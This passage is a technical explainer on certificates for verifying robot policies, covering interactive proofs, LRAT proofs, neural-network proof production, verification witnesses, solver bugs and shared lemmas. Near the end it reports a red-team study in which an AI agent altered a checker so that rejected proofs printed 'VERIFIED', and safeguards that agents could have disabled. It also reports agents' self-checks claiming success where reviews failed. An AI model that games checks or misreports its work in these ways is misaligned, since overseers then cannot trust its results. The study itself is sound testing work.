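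These figures are 25 years old and come from a simple property whose proofs follow predictable patterns. Proofs about a policy's behaviour may offer more choices at each step, and then the oracle would need more bits. A wrong oracle can't make the checker accept a false claim, because the checker applies only valid rules. But the checker has to include a small search engine, which the party has to trust.

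Necula's chapter describes a range of such choices. At one end, the code carries little more than type declarations, and the recipient's verifier does nearly everything else. At the other, *foundational* proof-carrying code makes the verifier as small as possible, but the supplier must send very detailed proofs. A party that most wants a small trusted base will probably need a larger certificate.

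### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

So far, each certificate has been a file that the checker reads. The party could instead question the prover, choosing the questions at random and accepting a tiny chance of being fooled. Every problem in PSPACE has a protocol of this kind in which the party's work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, a result known as IP = PSPACE. The limit on short invariants therefore doesn't apply, although the prover may need exponential time.

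*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) illustrates the idea with two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points makes the networks identical. The party secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the claim is false, the prover can only guess, so its probability of answering 20 such questions correctly is about one in a million. Nobody knows a short certificate for such claims in general.

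The protocols turn a Boolean formula into a polynomial. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the polynomial always agrees with the formula, but it also has values at other numbers. At x = y = ½, the polynomial for "x or y" equals ¾, and three of the four assignments make "x or y" true. In general, setting every variable to ½ gives the share of assignments that make the formula true, provided that no variable is squared in the polynomial.

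The formula "x and not x" is never true, but its polynomial, x − x², equals ¼ at x = ½. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the protocol can replace x² with x without changing the polynomial's value at 0 or 1. The polynomial becomes x − x = 0, which is the correct share of inputs that make the formula true.

The claim "this SAT query is unsatisfiable" has become "this polynomial is 0 at ½". The polynomial may be too long to write down, so the party works backwards from the formula's output, one gate at a time. If the last gate is an "and", the prover states the values of its two inputs, and the party checks that they multiply to the claimed value. If the claimed value was false, at least one of the new values must be false too. Each step therefore moves the false value closer to the variables, whose values the party can work out itself.

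A false claim by the prover can turn into a true one only when the party makes a random choice, for example when the protocol replaces x² with x. At that step, the prover sends a polynomial in x alone, of degree at most 2. The party checks that it fits the earlier claim, then picks a random number for x and continues from there. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two values of x, so a false one survives only if the party happens to pick one of those values. The party picks from about 2 × 10¹⁸ numbers, because the programs calculate with remainders after division by the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. Using remainders also avoids rounding errors.

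Earlier protocols were impractical because the prover had to go through every possible assignment. Couillard and colleagues solved this for programs that use binary decision diagrams, whose end points are true and false. They showed that the intermediate steps of the ordinary calculation already contain the polynomials the prover needs. Their solver solved 96 of 172 logic problems with "for all" and "there exists" within ten minutes each, while three established solvers solved 98, 87 and 91. Answering the party's questions took about 2.8 times as long as solving the problem.

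They also compared their method with a solver called PGBDDQ, which writes a conventional proof, on formulas that describe a domino-placing game. The largest satisfiable instance, at size 40, gave these results:

| | Interactive protocol | Conventional proof |
|---|---|---|
| Time to solve and certify | 25 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Data the party receives or exchanges | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
| Time for the party to check | 0.95 seconds | 86 minutes |

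The times exaggerate the advantage because the conventional solver and its checker are written in Python, which is slow. The amount of data is a fairer comparison, and that gap grew from a factor of 7 at size 10 to 56 at size 40. Two other families of problems showed no such advantage. They have many variables but very small decision diagrams, so conventional proofs are short. In the domino tests, the party's chance of accepting a wrong answer was below one in a billion, and repeating the protocol lowers it further.

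An interactive proof convinces only the party that asks the questions. A transcript does not convince anyone else, because someone who writes both sides of the conversation can choose questions that suit false answers. Each party therefore has to question the prover separately. Cryptography can turn the conversation into a file that anyone can check. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that every computation has a short certificate of this kind, but the result depends on either an idealised source of randomness or a new complexity assumption.

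iSMC applies the protocol to model checking. Its solver records the sequence of operations it performed on decision diagrams, and the party asks random questions about this record without repeating the operations. When the prover had up to 15 minutes, the party never needed more than 3.6 seconds, and the chance of error stayed below 3 in 10 million. The price is a slower solver, on average 5.84 times slower than the established model checker NuSMV.

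The party's time grows with the length of the record. For the robot, the search for reachable states ends after about ten rounds, with or without the sensors. A 60-bit counter that starts at 0 needs 2⁶⁰ rounds to reach all its values, and the record could become just as long. So iSMC takes the party little time when a system reaches all its states in few steps, even if it has a great many states.

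Modern SAT solvers work differently and need another protocol. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and Krasotin, 2024) gives a protocol for an older solving method that produces much longer proofs than current solvers do. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) covers any resolution proof. The party's checking work grows in proportion to the formula's size, plus a tiny amount that depends on the proof's length. On formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, checking was several orders of magnitude faster than with a conventional checker, but the provers took about 150 times as long as the SAT solver PicoSAT.

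That protocol needs two provers that can't exchange information, or one that answers certain questions without remembering earlier ones. The party can't confirm either condition. Czerner and colleagues therefore say that such protocols offer safety but not security, meaning that they catch mistakes but not necessarily deliberate cheating. One of iSMC's improvements, which lets the prover discard data as it goes, also assumes a prover that remembers nothing. A party that suspects the developer of cheating would need the slower version of iSMC that doesn't assume this, or a certificate it can read itself.

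## What does checking cost, and what must the party still trust?

A party needs a computer to check its own certificate, and the time this takes depends mainly on how much the checker has to compute itself.

| Certificate | What the checker does | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | Computes one average per state | The number of states and steps in the model |
| Proof with hints | Follows the proof line by line | The length of the proof |
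| Invariant | Solves a few SAT queries | Nothing the party can measure beforehand |

The table ranks the checks by how well a party can predict their running time, which doesn't always match how fast they are. Lemma L gives three trivial SAT queries, with or without the robot's twenty extra sensors. A value vector with 75 million entries could take the verified checker of Chatterjee and colleagues about 40 minutes, if it kept to 30 seconds per million states. A party can estimate that time in advance, but a SAT query of modest size may take anywhere from a second to a week.

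### Proofs with hints

A party can ask the prover for proofs that the SAT queries are unsatisfiable instead of solving them itself, but the checker then has to search for any steps that a proof leaves out. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced a format called LRAT that removes this search. Each line of an LRAT proof adds a clause and gives a hint listing the earlier clauses the checker needs, in the order it needs them.

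Suppose that a query comes down to four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values of x and y satisfy all four, and the proof takes two lines.

| Line | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then holds only if y is true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true. |
| 6 | The empty clause | 5, 3, 4 | Takes x as true from clause 5. Clause 3 then holds only if y is true, which makes clause 4 false. |

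Without the hints, the checker would have to search the formula to find which clauses matter. This is easy with four clauses, but in a real proof a single line can depend on thousands of them. LRAT proofs also contain lines that delete clauses to save memory. The checker doesn't need to verify these lines, because deleting a clause cannot make a formula harder to satisfy.

A party doesn't have to trust the hints, since a wrong one only makes the check fail. In the original method, a solver wrote a proof without hints, an ordinary program called drat-trim added them, and a small checker tested the result. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote two such checkers and proved them correct with the theorem provers Coq and ACL2. Some newer solvers write the hints themselves.

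A checker that has been proved correct can also be fast. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a November 2026 preprint by Tobias Philipp, reports on verified checkers written by AI agents. Its LRAT checker matched the speed of the fastest unverified program on 65 proofs of between 10 MB and 4.6 GB, and with eight threads it took 38% as long as that program. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an older verified checker, but cake_lpr's proof also covers the compiled machine code, whereas a party that uses the faster checker must trust the compiler.

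### When checking takes longer than proving

Froleyks, Yu and Biere, in *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking*, submitted 20 hard checks to the SAT Competition 2025. The checks came from witness circuits that ric3 produced in the 2024 hardware competition, all of them correct. They ran each check with MiniSat, an older SAT solver.

| Circuit | Time ric3 took to find the proof | Check | MiniSat's time |
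|---|---|---|---|
| x-epic a19-p15 | 0.64 seconds | Transition | More than 10 hours |
| float-benchs zonotope 2 | 38 seconds | Transition | 394 seconds |
| VexRiscv-regch0-20-p1 | 151 seconds | Step | 46 minutes |
| nla dijkstra-u valuebound1 | 823 seconds | Transition | More than 10 hours |
| nla dijkstra-u valuebound1 | 823 seconds | Step | More than 10 hours |

Eleven of the 20 checks ran for more than ten hours, and the other nine took at least ten times as long as ric3 had taken to find the proof. One likely reason is that a program like ric3 builds an invariant through many small SAT queries, while the checker checks the whole invariant at once.

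The three researchers picked these extreme cases to challenge SAT solvers. The competition used a newer solver, Kissat 4.0, which finished checking every valid certificate within the same ten hours. So the time it takes to check an invariant depends heavily on which solver the party uses. A party whose solver runs out of time has learned nothing about the policy. It can then ask the prover, who may have a better solver, for an LRAT proof of the same query. The proof file may be very large, but checking it needs no search.

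### What a neural network adds

When a neural network chooses the robot's direction, some proofs, such as the customer's, depend on what the network does. For those proofs, the step condition, Step(*s*, *t*), must contain all of the network's arithmetic. The customer's checker must verify that the network never turns the robot back before cell 4 in any state that satisfies the invariant. Each query covers one step, so it contains the network only once, however long the robot runs.

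Many networks consist of neurons called ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once a verifier has fixed whether each neuron is on or off, the network becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities, which are easy to solve. But *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) showed how a verifier can turn its work on these cases into a certificate. Its example has two neurons and two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes x₁ − x₂. The second multiplies the first neuron's output by −2 and outputs the result. The claim is that this result never lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

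| Case | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|
| First neuron off | x₁ − x₂ would be at most 0, but it is at least 2 − 1 = 1. |
| First on, second off | The result is 0, which is less than 0.25. |
| Both on | The second neuron's sum would be at least 0, but it equals −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2. |

The certificate is a tree whose branches are these cases. For each case, the prover supplies a list of multipliers, one for each linear equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. For the last case, this gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0, where b is the second neuron's sum. The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can never be 0. By Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever a case is impossible. The checker also confirms that the tree omits no case. It does not search, so its running time depends on the size of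 the tree.

Isac and colleagues added this method to Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, and tested it on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Marabou proved 113 claims, which involved more than 1.46 million final cases, or about 13,000 per claim. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. The checker rejected 77 cases across 16 claims, probably because of rounding errors. A more precise solver then confirmed that all 77 were impossible, taking less than 20 seconds for each. The proofs did not cover Marabou's initial simplification of each problem, so a party would have to trust that step.

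These networks are tiny compared with current AI models. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the size of Marabou's proofs could grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from each contradiction and deleted the intermediate facts that weren't needed to derive it. This reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The method helps with networks that Marabou can already handle, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth.

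According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same kind of rounding error as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover.

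### Witnesses for ordinary software

Certificates for ordinary programs can require a large checker. In the annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), a verifier that declares a program correct usually has to supply a *correctness witness*, which typically lists invariants for the program's loops. Other tools, called validators, then confirm or refute the witness. The invariants need not be inductive, so a validator may have to find missing facts itself. Several of the leading validators are full verifiers that also compete in the main contest.

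Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that the 2026 validators examined 229,118 witnesses from the contest for C programs, including witnesses for reported errors. The validators ran 24 million times and used 8 years of processor time, compared with 9 years for the verifiers. Each witness went to every suitable validator, so these totals don't mean that checking one witness takes nearly as long as finding it. The organisers still thought checking was too slow and cut the time limit for correctness witnesses from 15 minutes to 5, while verifiers kept 15. They wanted to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem was to solve.

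In the category for proving that a program never reaches an error, the verifier ESBMC-kind solved 7,273 tasks. It gave the right answer on another 2,456, but no validator confirmed its witnesses for those. In practice, a party would not know that those answers were right.

Validators also make mistakes. UAutomizer, the top-ranked validator for correctness witnesses, judged 74,061 witnesses correctly and confirmed 11 wrong ones. Goblint judged 52,863 correctly and made no mistakes, and it used 36 hours of processor time compared with UAutomizer's 810. These counts are not fully objective, because the organisers mostly settled the right verdict by a vote among the validators. The vote counted if at least two validators gave a verdict and at least 75% of them agreed, so a mistake shared by that many would have counted as correct.

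Verifiers need this scrutiny. Only 6 of the 72 that entered SV-COMP's overall category from 2018 to 2023 gave no invalid results, according to Masaryk University's lecture slides *Verification Witnesses, SV-COMP, and Test-Comp*. In 2026, correctness witnesses still had no format for memory safety, or for many programs with arrays or floating-point numbers. At SV-COMP, validation was optional in 2026 for the requirement that a program eventually stop, and will be mandatory from 2027.

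### Bugs in solvers and checkers

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* tests whether AI agents can build better checkers. Philipp set the goals and reviewed the specifications, and the agents wrote all the code and proofs. For most kinds of certificate, they wrote one checker in Isabelle/HOL and a faster one in Rust. They proved the faster one correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. But Verus turns each proof into queries for the solver z3 and relies on its answers being correct, so the agents changed z3 to write a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer, and checked those certificates too.

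They did this for 20 pieces of software, three of which were the new Rust checkers themselves. The checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 queries. Checking took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus's original verification. The two times differed much more for some programs. One of the three Rust checkers took 75 seconds to verify and 545 seconds to check, while another took 1,291 seconds to verify and 743 seconds to check.

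Philipp, the only author, timed everything on one laptop that was doing other work, so the times are rough. The other 17 pieces of software were examples from his own earlier tutorial or ones that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features, so the 100% success rate on them is weak evidence of success on other people's code. The bugs are stronger evidence because anyone can reproduce them from the short examples in the paper.

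| Program | Type | Bug |
|---|---|---|
| drat-trim | Proof checker | Reads −010 as −8, because the leading zero makes it treat the number as octal |
| lrat-check | Proof checker | Accepts an empty clause with no hints |
| lrat-trim | Proof checker | Draws a false conclusion from a clause that is always true, such as "x or not x" |
| z3 | Solver | Misses a solution to a simple problem about sets of numbers |
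| clasp | Solver | Reports that a problem with two solutions has none |
| Boolector and Bitwuzla | Solvers | Misread some names in the input, which can lead to a wrong "unsatisfiable" |
| Sundance | Solver | Ignores the commands that withdraw an assumption |

For example, suppose a formula requires x₈ to be true and x₁₀ to be false, with the second requirement written as −010. The formula is satisfiable, but drat-trim reads the second requirement as "x₈ is false", finds a contradiction, and accepts a one-line proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. If satisfying the formula meant that the robot could leave its invariant, a party using drat-trim could accept a certificate for an unsafe robot.

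Sundance's bug is harder to notice because its proofs are valid. If the input includes "x = 1", withdraws it and then includes "x = 2", Sundance combines the two and proves that they contradict each other. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepts that proof, which is correct but for a different formula from the one the input specifies. A party's own software should therefore produce the formula, as in Necula's scheme.

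Philipp reported most of the bugs on 18 November 2026. Three days later, clasp's developers had fixed theirs and z3's developers had fixed two of three, but no one had answered the report about drat-trim.

### What an accepted certificate leaves to trust

Even with a perfect proof, a party relies on at least five things.

| Item | How it could mislead a party | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement's wording | The customer writes "is at cell 4" instead of "arrives at cell 4", so a robot that dies there passes. | Testing the formula on example runs |
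| The model's match to the world | On a cold day each move uses 1.2 units, and the real robot stops between cells 2 and 1 on the way back. | Comparing the model with logs from the real robot |
| The parser, which reads the files | It reads a different number from the one in the file. | A second parser written by someone else |
| The checker | It skips a test, or prints "accepted" after a rejection. | A proof of correctness, and a second checker |
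| The compiler and the hardware | The program that runs differs from the one that someone proved correct, or a memory fault changes the result. | Running the check on a different machine with a different compiler |

Many certificates add to this list. If an invariant comes without LRAT proofs, the party must trust its SAT solver. A value vector needs a checker with exact arithmetic, because of the rounding errors described earlier. For an "eventually" requirement, the party must also trust the program that builds the automaton.

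The printing problem occurred in Philipp's study, where an AI agent assigned to attack the system changed a few lines of code so that, with a certain setting on, a rejected proof produced the message "VERIFIED". The altered checker still passed its correctness proof, because that proof covered the decision but not the code that printed it. In deliberate tests, the verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools that policed the agents' work let attacks through in six places. Philipp fixed all six, though this doesn't rule out attacks that nobody thought of. The safeguards also ran under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might have succeeded.

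Even when everything else is verified, the party must still trust the requirement and the model. No proof can show that a specification is the right one. One of Philipp's checkers could copy its input to a stranger and still satisfy its specification, which requires only that the proofs it accepts are valid. Published standards contain mistakes too. He found that one definition in SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, had a misplaced bracket and made no sense as written. One of his own specifications failed four of six reviews, although the programming agents' own checks had reported full success each time. The reviewers were also AI agents, nearly all running the same AI model as the programming agents, so they may have missed the same things.

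Humans still had to review specifications totaling 2,546 lines of Isabelle and about as many of Rust, compared with the more than 130,000 lines that the agents wrote. The Isabelle specification for LRAT alone is 26 lines. This is probably the best case for a small trusted base, because everyone agrees on what "unsatisfiable" means, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of "the robot is safe in the corridor".

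### What a party can do without an expert

A party without formal training can run the checker and get a second one from someone with no connection to the prover. It can also test whether the checker rejects certificates that should fail. If the resident changes the battery in the model from 8 units to 7, the checker should reject the certificate. If the insurer lowers its limit from 5% to 3%, the checker should reject the certificate because the starting value is 4%. Such tests catch crude faults, but not a fault like drat-trim's, which appears only with unusual input.

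Parties can judge some parts of the trusted base better than experts can. If an expert describes a few runs in plain language, the customer can say which ones are acceptable. A run where the robot stops working at the customer's door would quickly show what is wrong with "is at cell 4". The expert can also list the model's assumptions, such as "nobody moves the robot by hand" and "the battery always charges fully". The resident may know that children carry the robot down the corridor, which nobody could learn from the certificate.

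Other tasks need training:

- writing the requirement as a formula, and building the automaton if there is one
- confirming that the step condition describes the robot and its policy
- reading the theorem that someone has proved about the checker, and finding out what it leaves out
- deciding what to do when a check runs out of time.

The party should choose this expert itself, because an expert employed by the developer could write a weaker formula, and every later check would then succeed.

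## What happens when several certificates rest on the same lemma?

The resident and the customer both rely on lemma L, which fixes the battery level for each cell and direction. The insurer doesn't, because its value vector passes the averaging test on every state of the model. A faulty checker that accepted a false L could therefore mislead both the resident and the customer, although each has its own certificate and runs its own check.

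### Proofs that depend on a lemma

The resident's and the customer's certificates come down to four SAT queries.

| Possible fault | Formula that the fault would make true | Who needs the query |
|---|---|---|
| The start lies outside L | Start(*s*) ∧ ¬L(*s*) | Resident and customer |
| A step leads out of L | L(*s*) ∧ Step(*s*, *t*) ∧ ¬L(*t*) | Resident and customer |
| A state in L is forbidden | L(*s*) ∧ Forbidden(*s*) | Resident |
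| A step from L neither delivers nor lowers V | L(*s*) ∧ Step(*s*, *t*) ∧ ¬Delivery(*s*, *t*) ∧ V(*t*) ≥ V(*s*) | Customer |

The queries that both parties need are the ones that prove L. Each of the others proves one party's requirement *relative to* L, meaning that the requirement holds if L does. The party can't rely on a relative proof until somebody also proves L.

Lemmas can rest on other lemmas. The ranking function V works in any state where the battery holds at least 1 unit. The prover could state this battery condition as a separate lemma, B, and derive B from L. The customer's query would then contain B but not L, so a customer who checked only that query would have no reason to think of L.

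The *dependency closure* of a certificate is the set of all lemmas it uses, directly or through other lemmas. To find it, a program lists the lemmas that the certificate cites, adds the lemmas that their proofs cite, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. The closure of the customer's certificate consists of lemmas B and L. The closure of the insurer's certificate is empty, although the insurer still relies on the model and on its checker.

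The checkers for SMT solvers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* apply the same idea to the steps of a single proof. Only the steps that the final contradiction depends on, called the *cone*, have to pass. If one file held all three parties' proofs, the insurer could still accept its own proof even if a step used only in the customer's proof was faulty.

A closure belongs to a particular proof, so another proof of the same requirement may have a different closure. The resident's requirement also follows from the looser lemma in which "equals" becomes "is at least". A prover could give the resident that lemma and the customer L, and the two closures would then have nothing in common. Both lemmas would still depend on the same facts in the model, namely that docking fills the battery and that each move uses 1 unit.

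### Who stores the lemma, and who checks it

Suppose that *k* parties use the same lemma. Its proof costs *c* to store or to check, and each party's own part costs *a*.

| Arrangement | Total storage | Total checking |
|---|---|---|
| Own copies: every certificate includes the lemma's proof | k(c + a) | k(c + a) |
| Shared file: the prover stores the lemma's proof once, and every party checks it | c + ka | k(c + a) |
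| Shared checker: someone whom all the parties trust checks the lemma, and each party checks only its own part | c + ka | c + ka |

Suppose 12 parties have certificates that rest on the same lemma. The lemma's proof is 500 megabytes and takes 50 minutes to check, and each party's own part is 20 megabytes and takes 2 minutes. If each party stores and checks its own copy of the proof, the total is 6,240 megabytes and 624 minutes. Sharing one file cuts the storage to 740 megabytes but doesn't change the checking time. Sharing a checker as well cuts the checking time to 74 minutes.

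Whether the parties have their own copies of the proof or share one file, each spends 52 minutes checking it, and they can all work at the same time, so no one spends the full 624 minutes. They also don't need to trust whoever hosts a shared file. If the host sent the resident a damaged copy of the proof, either the resident's check would fail or the copy would happen to contain another valid proof of the same lemma, which would do no harm.

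A shared checker saves the most work, but it requires the parties to trust a central verifier, which separate certificates were meant to avoid. They trust it with less than they would a single verifier for everything, because they rely on it to check only one formula, which they can all read. But the lemma is usually the hard part of the proof. In the resident's case, the only remaining step is to check that none of the eight states in L is forbidden.

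Sharing a lemma among *k* certificates reduces the total work by at most a factor of *k*, and the saving approaches *k* only when the lemma takes much more work than the parties' own parts combined. If the lemma and each party's own part take equal work, the saving is always less than a factor of 2. Certificates for several probability bounds at once are a favourable case, because nearly all the work is in the flow conditions on their common vector.

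### Local and global proofs

Researchers in distributed computing study a related trade-off in networks where each computer, or *node*, can see only itself and its close neighbours. *Local verification of global proofs* (Feuilloley and Hirvonen, 2018) compares three ways for a prover to convince all the nodes that a claim about the network is true. A local proof gives each node its own label, a global proof gives every node the same string, and a mixed proof does both.

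The *price of locality* is the total size of the labels in the best local proof, divided by the total size of the best mixed proof. With *n* nodes, the price is between 1 and *n*. If each party is a node, giving each party its own copy resembles a local proof and sharing one file resembles a mixed proof, so the price becomes k(c + a) / (c + ka). In the example with 12 parties, it is about 8.4.

The size of a certificate depends on the claim. The sizes below are in bits and leave out constant factors. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes.

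| Claim | All local labels together | Best mixed proof | Price of locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one node is selected | n log n | log n | n |
| The selected links form a minimum spanning tree | n log² n | n log n | log n |
| At least one node is selected | n log n | n log n | Constant |

To prove that at most one node is selected, the prover publishes the selected node's identity number. A second selected node would reject because the number is not its own. Without a common string, each of the *n* nodes must store the number in its own label.

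A proof that at least one node in a network is selected has to convince even distant nodes that a selected node exists. Labels can do this by giving each node its distance to a selected node, which varies across the network. Feuilloley and Hirvonen proved that adding a string common to all nodes shortens these proofs by at most a constant factor. For certificates, this suggests checking how much of the parties' proofs is identical before building a system to share the common parts.

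A common string may even need more bits than all the separate labels combined. To prove that two colours are enough for a network, the prover can give each node one bit, its own colour. A common string would have to show which node has which colour, and Feuilloley and Hirvonen conjecture that it must be longer than all the separate bits together by a factor of about log *n*.

Unlike the parties, who each have their own requirement, the nodes all check one claim together. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) illustrates this joint check with nodes that must find out whether their network is a line or a ring. A node in the middle of a line has two neighbours, like every node in a ring, so it can't tell the difference alone. The prover therefore labels each node with its distance from one end. A node with label 0 must have one neighbour, and a node with a higher label must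 have a neighbour whose label is one lower. In a ring, at least one node finds that the labels break these rules.

The other nodes in the ring may find nothing wrong, because the definition guarantees only that at least one node rejects a false claim. A node therefore can't conclude from its own acceptance that the claim is true. The same problem would arise if the parties split the work on L, with the resident checking the outbound steps and the customer checking the return. Each would save about half the effort, but L holds only if both accept. Silence counts as acceptance in a network, but among parties who distrust each other it may also mean that somebody never ran the check.

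### Copying a lemma at every use

If each of the *k* certificates includes its own copy of the lemma, their total length is at most *k* times what it would be with one shared copy, because each certificate contains the lemma only once. A proof that repeats a lemma at every use can grow much faster.

Suppose the prover wants to show that after 2³⁰ round trips the robot is back at the dock with a full battery. Lemma 0 says that one round trip has this result. Lemma 1 covers two trips by using lemma 0 twice, lemma 2 covers four trips by using lemma 1 twice, and so on up to lemma 30. A proof that cites earlier lemmas has 31 short parts. If every use included a fresh copy, the proof of lemma 0 would appear more than a billion times. (Nobody would prove this claim in such a way, since L gives it immediately.)

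In proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, a resolution proof is *tree-like* if it uses each derived clause only once, so a clause needed twice must be derived twice. The survey *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (2013) describes how successive papers widened the known gap in length between tree-like proofs and proofs that may reuse clauses. The gap is nearly as large as possible for one family of formulas, where the shortest proofs with reuse grow in proportion to the formula size *n* and the shortest tree-like proofs grow exponentially in *n* / log *n*.

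*Resolution Trees with Lemmas* (2008) shows that if a resolution tree may cite any clause proved earlier in the same tree, it needs to be at most polynomially longer than a proof with unrestricted reuse. The proof file has to number each lemma, as LRAT files already do for clauses. A prover who wants every party's certificate to be self-contained can therefore include each shared lemma once per file and cite it from there, which increases the total length by at most a factor of *k*.

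### Certificates that support each other

A certificate can safely cite a lemma whose proof does not depend on that certificate. If two certificates cite each other, the result can be sound or worthless, and the difference is easy to miss.

Let x and y be two bits that start at 0. At every step, each bit takes the other's old value. One party requires that x is always 0, and another requires that y is always 0. The proof for x assumes that y is 0, and the proof for y assumes that x is 0. This is sound because both bits start at 0 and each proof uses the other's claim one step earlier, so the claims hold after one step, then after two, and so on. Together, "x = 0" and "y = 0" form an ordinary inductive invariant.

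Now let the rules be x′ = y′ and y′ = x′, so that the new values only have to be equal. The two proofs look the same as before. They correctly show that if y′ is 0 then x′ is 0, and that if x′ is 0 then y′ is 0. But the system may go from x = y = 0 to x′ = y′ = 1, which obeys both rules and breaks both requirements. Each proof assumes the other's claim about the same step, so neither proof establishes its claim.

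Requirements that something must eventually happen fail even when the bits take old values. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) discusses two processes that copy each other's variable, with both variables starting at 0. Suppose each process must ensure that its own variable eventually equals 1. Each meets this requirement if the other does, because it copies the other's variable, but both variables stay at 0 forever.

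Abadi and Lamport explain the difference by when a violation occurs. A process breaks a "never" requirement at a particular step, so the first process to do so would break its promise while the other was still keeping its own, which the relative proofs exclude. There is no such first violation to exclude for an "eventually" requirement, because no process breaks it at a particular step. They also show that a careless rule for combining such promises can prove anything. If every assumption and guarantee is the same always-false statement, each implies the others, and the rule would accept that statement as proved. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) also describe mutual dependence between assumptions and guarantees as a known source of unsound proofs.

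Suppose the dock's owner requires the robot to keep coming back to charge. The customer could receive a proof that deliveries never stop if charging never stops, and the dock's owner could receive a proof that charging never stops if deliveries never stop. Both proofs are correct even for the robot with the 7-unit battery, which makes one delivery and goes flat in cell 1 on its way back.

A checker can prevent circular proofs by putting all the lemmas in order and allowing each proof to cite only earlier ones. If the certificates come in separate files, the parties can't rule out circularity by checking each file on its own. The customer would have to collect every file its certificate depends on, directly or indirectly, and confirm that its own requirement is not among those dependencies.

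### Assuming everyone else's requirement

For "never" requirements, Just-Assume verification deliberately uses circular support. In *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)*, Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues (2017) prove each requirement of a hardware design while assuming all the others, even if those are unproven. A *local* proof shows that if every requirement has held so far, the next step cannot break the one being proved. A *global* proof does not assume the other requirements.

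All the requirements hold globally exactly when each of them holds locally. If a run broke any requirements, one would be the first to break, and its local proof would fail because all the requirements had held until then. If even one local proof fails, the others establish much less. A requirement that holds locally may still fail globally, but then every run that breaks it breaks some other requirement first.

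The paper's example is an 8-bit counter that should return to 0 when it reaches 128 and whenever a request signal is on. Because of a bug, it returns to 0 only when both happen together. One requirement is that the count never exceeds 128. Another is that the request signal is always on, which is false because the signal comes from outside. The first requirement has an easy local proof that assumes the second, since the counter does return to 0 at 128 if the signal is always on. In reality, the counter runs past 128 if the signal is off when it gets there.

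Checking both requirements locally took at most 0.02 seconds at every size from 8 to 20 bits. The model checker abc took 1,278 seconds to find the real violation in an 18-bit counter and failed to find it within an hour at 20 bits.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested designs from the 2012 and 2013 hardware competitions. The table shows four of the designs in which some requirements fail. The global search had a 10-hour limit per design and ran out of time on 6s207 and 6s380, so more of their requirements may be false.

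| Design | Requirements | Found false by a global search | Failed the local check | Time for all local checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6s254 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 2 seconds |
| 6s207 | 33 | 10 | 2 | 22 seconds |
| 6s335 | 61 | 26 | 20 | 56 seconds |
| 6s380 | 897 | 399 | 3 | 550 seconds |

In 6s380, at least 396 requirements are false and still have valid local proofs. This suits an engineer, who fixes the three faults that come first and runs the check again, but it would badly mislead 396 parties who each looked only at their own certificate. A local certificate assures a party only that its requirement will not be the first to break. To know that the requirement holds, the party also has to see everyone else's certificates pass.

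Local proofs probably don't save enough time to justify using them for a handful of parties. On eight designs where every requirement was true, local proofs were clearly faster for two and took about as long as global proofs for the other six. The advantage may be larger when there are thousands of requirements. For nine requirements that the researchers picked at random from a design with 10,789, local proofs took 2 to 8 seconds each and global proofs took 10 to 370 seconds. An honest prover with three parties has time to give each a global proof.

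Reusing lemmas from one requirement to the next helped much more than the assumptions did on those eight designs. The lemmas IC3 adds to make one requirement inductive hold in every reachable state, so the program can start from them when it checks the next requirement. With reuse, one design took about 12 minutes instead of 2.7 hours. Three others were unfinished after 10 hours without reuse and took between 35 minutes and 6.5 hours with it, although one still had two unsolved requirements. Only one design, which had just five requirements, was slower with reuse.

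A fact that IC3 finds during a local proof holds only on runs where every requirement has held so far. Any certificate that reuses the fact therefore depends on all the other parties' requirements, even if its own proof did not assume them, and its dependency closure must include them.

### One log for many queries

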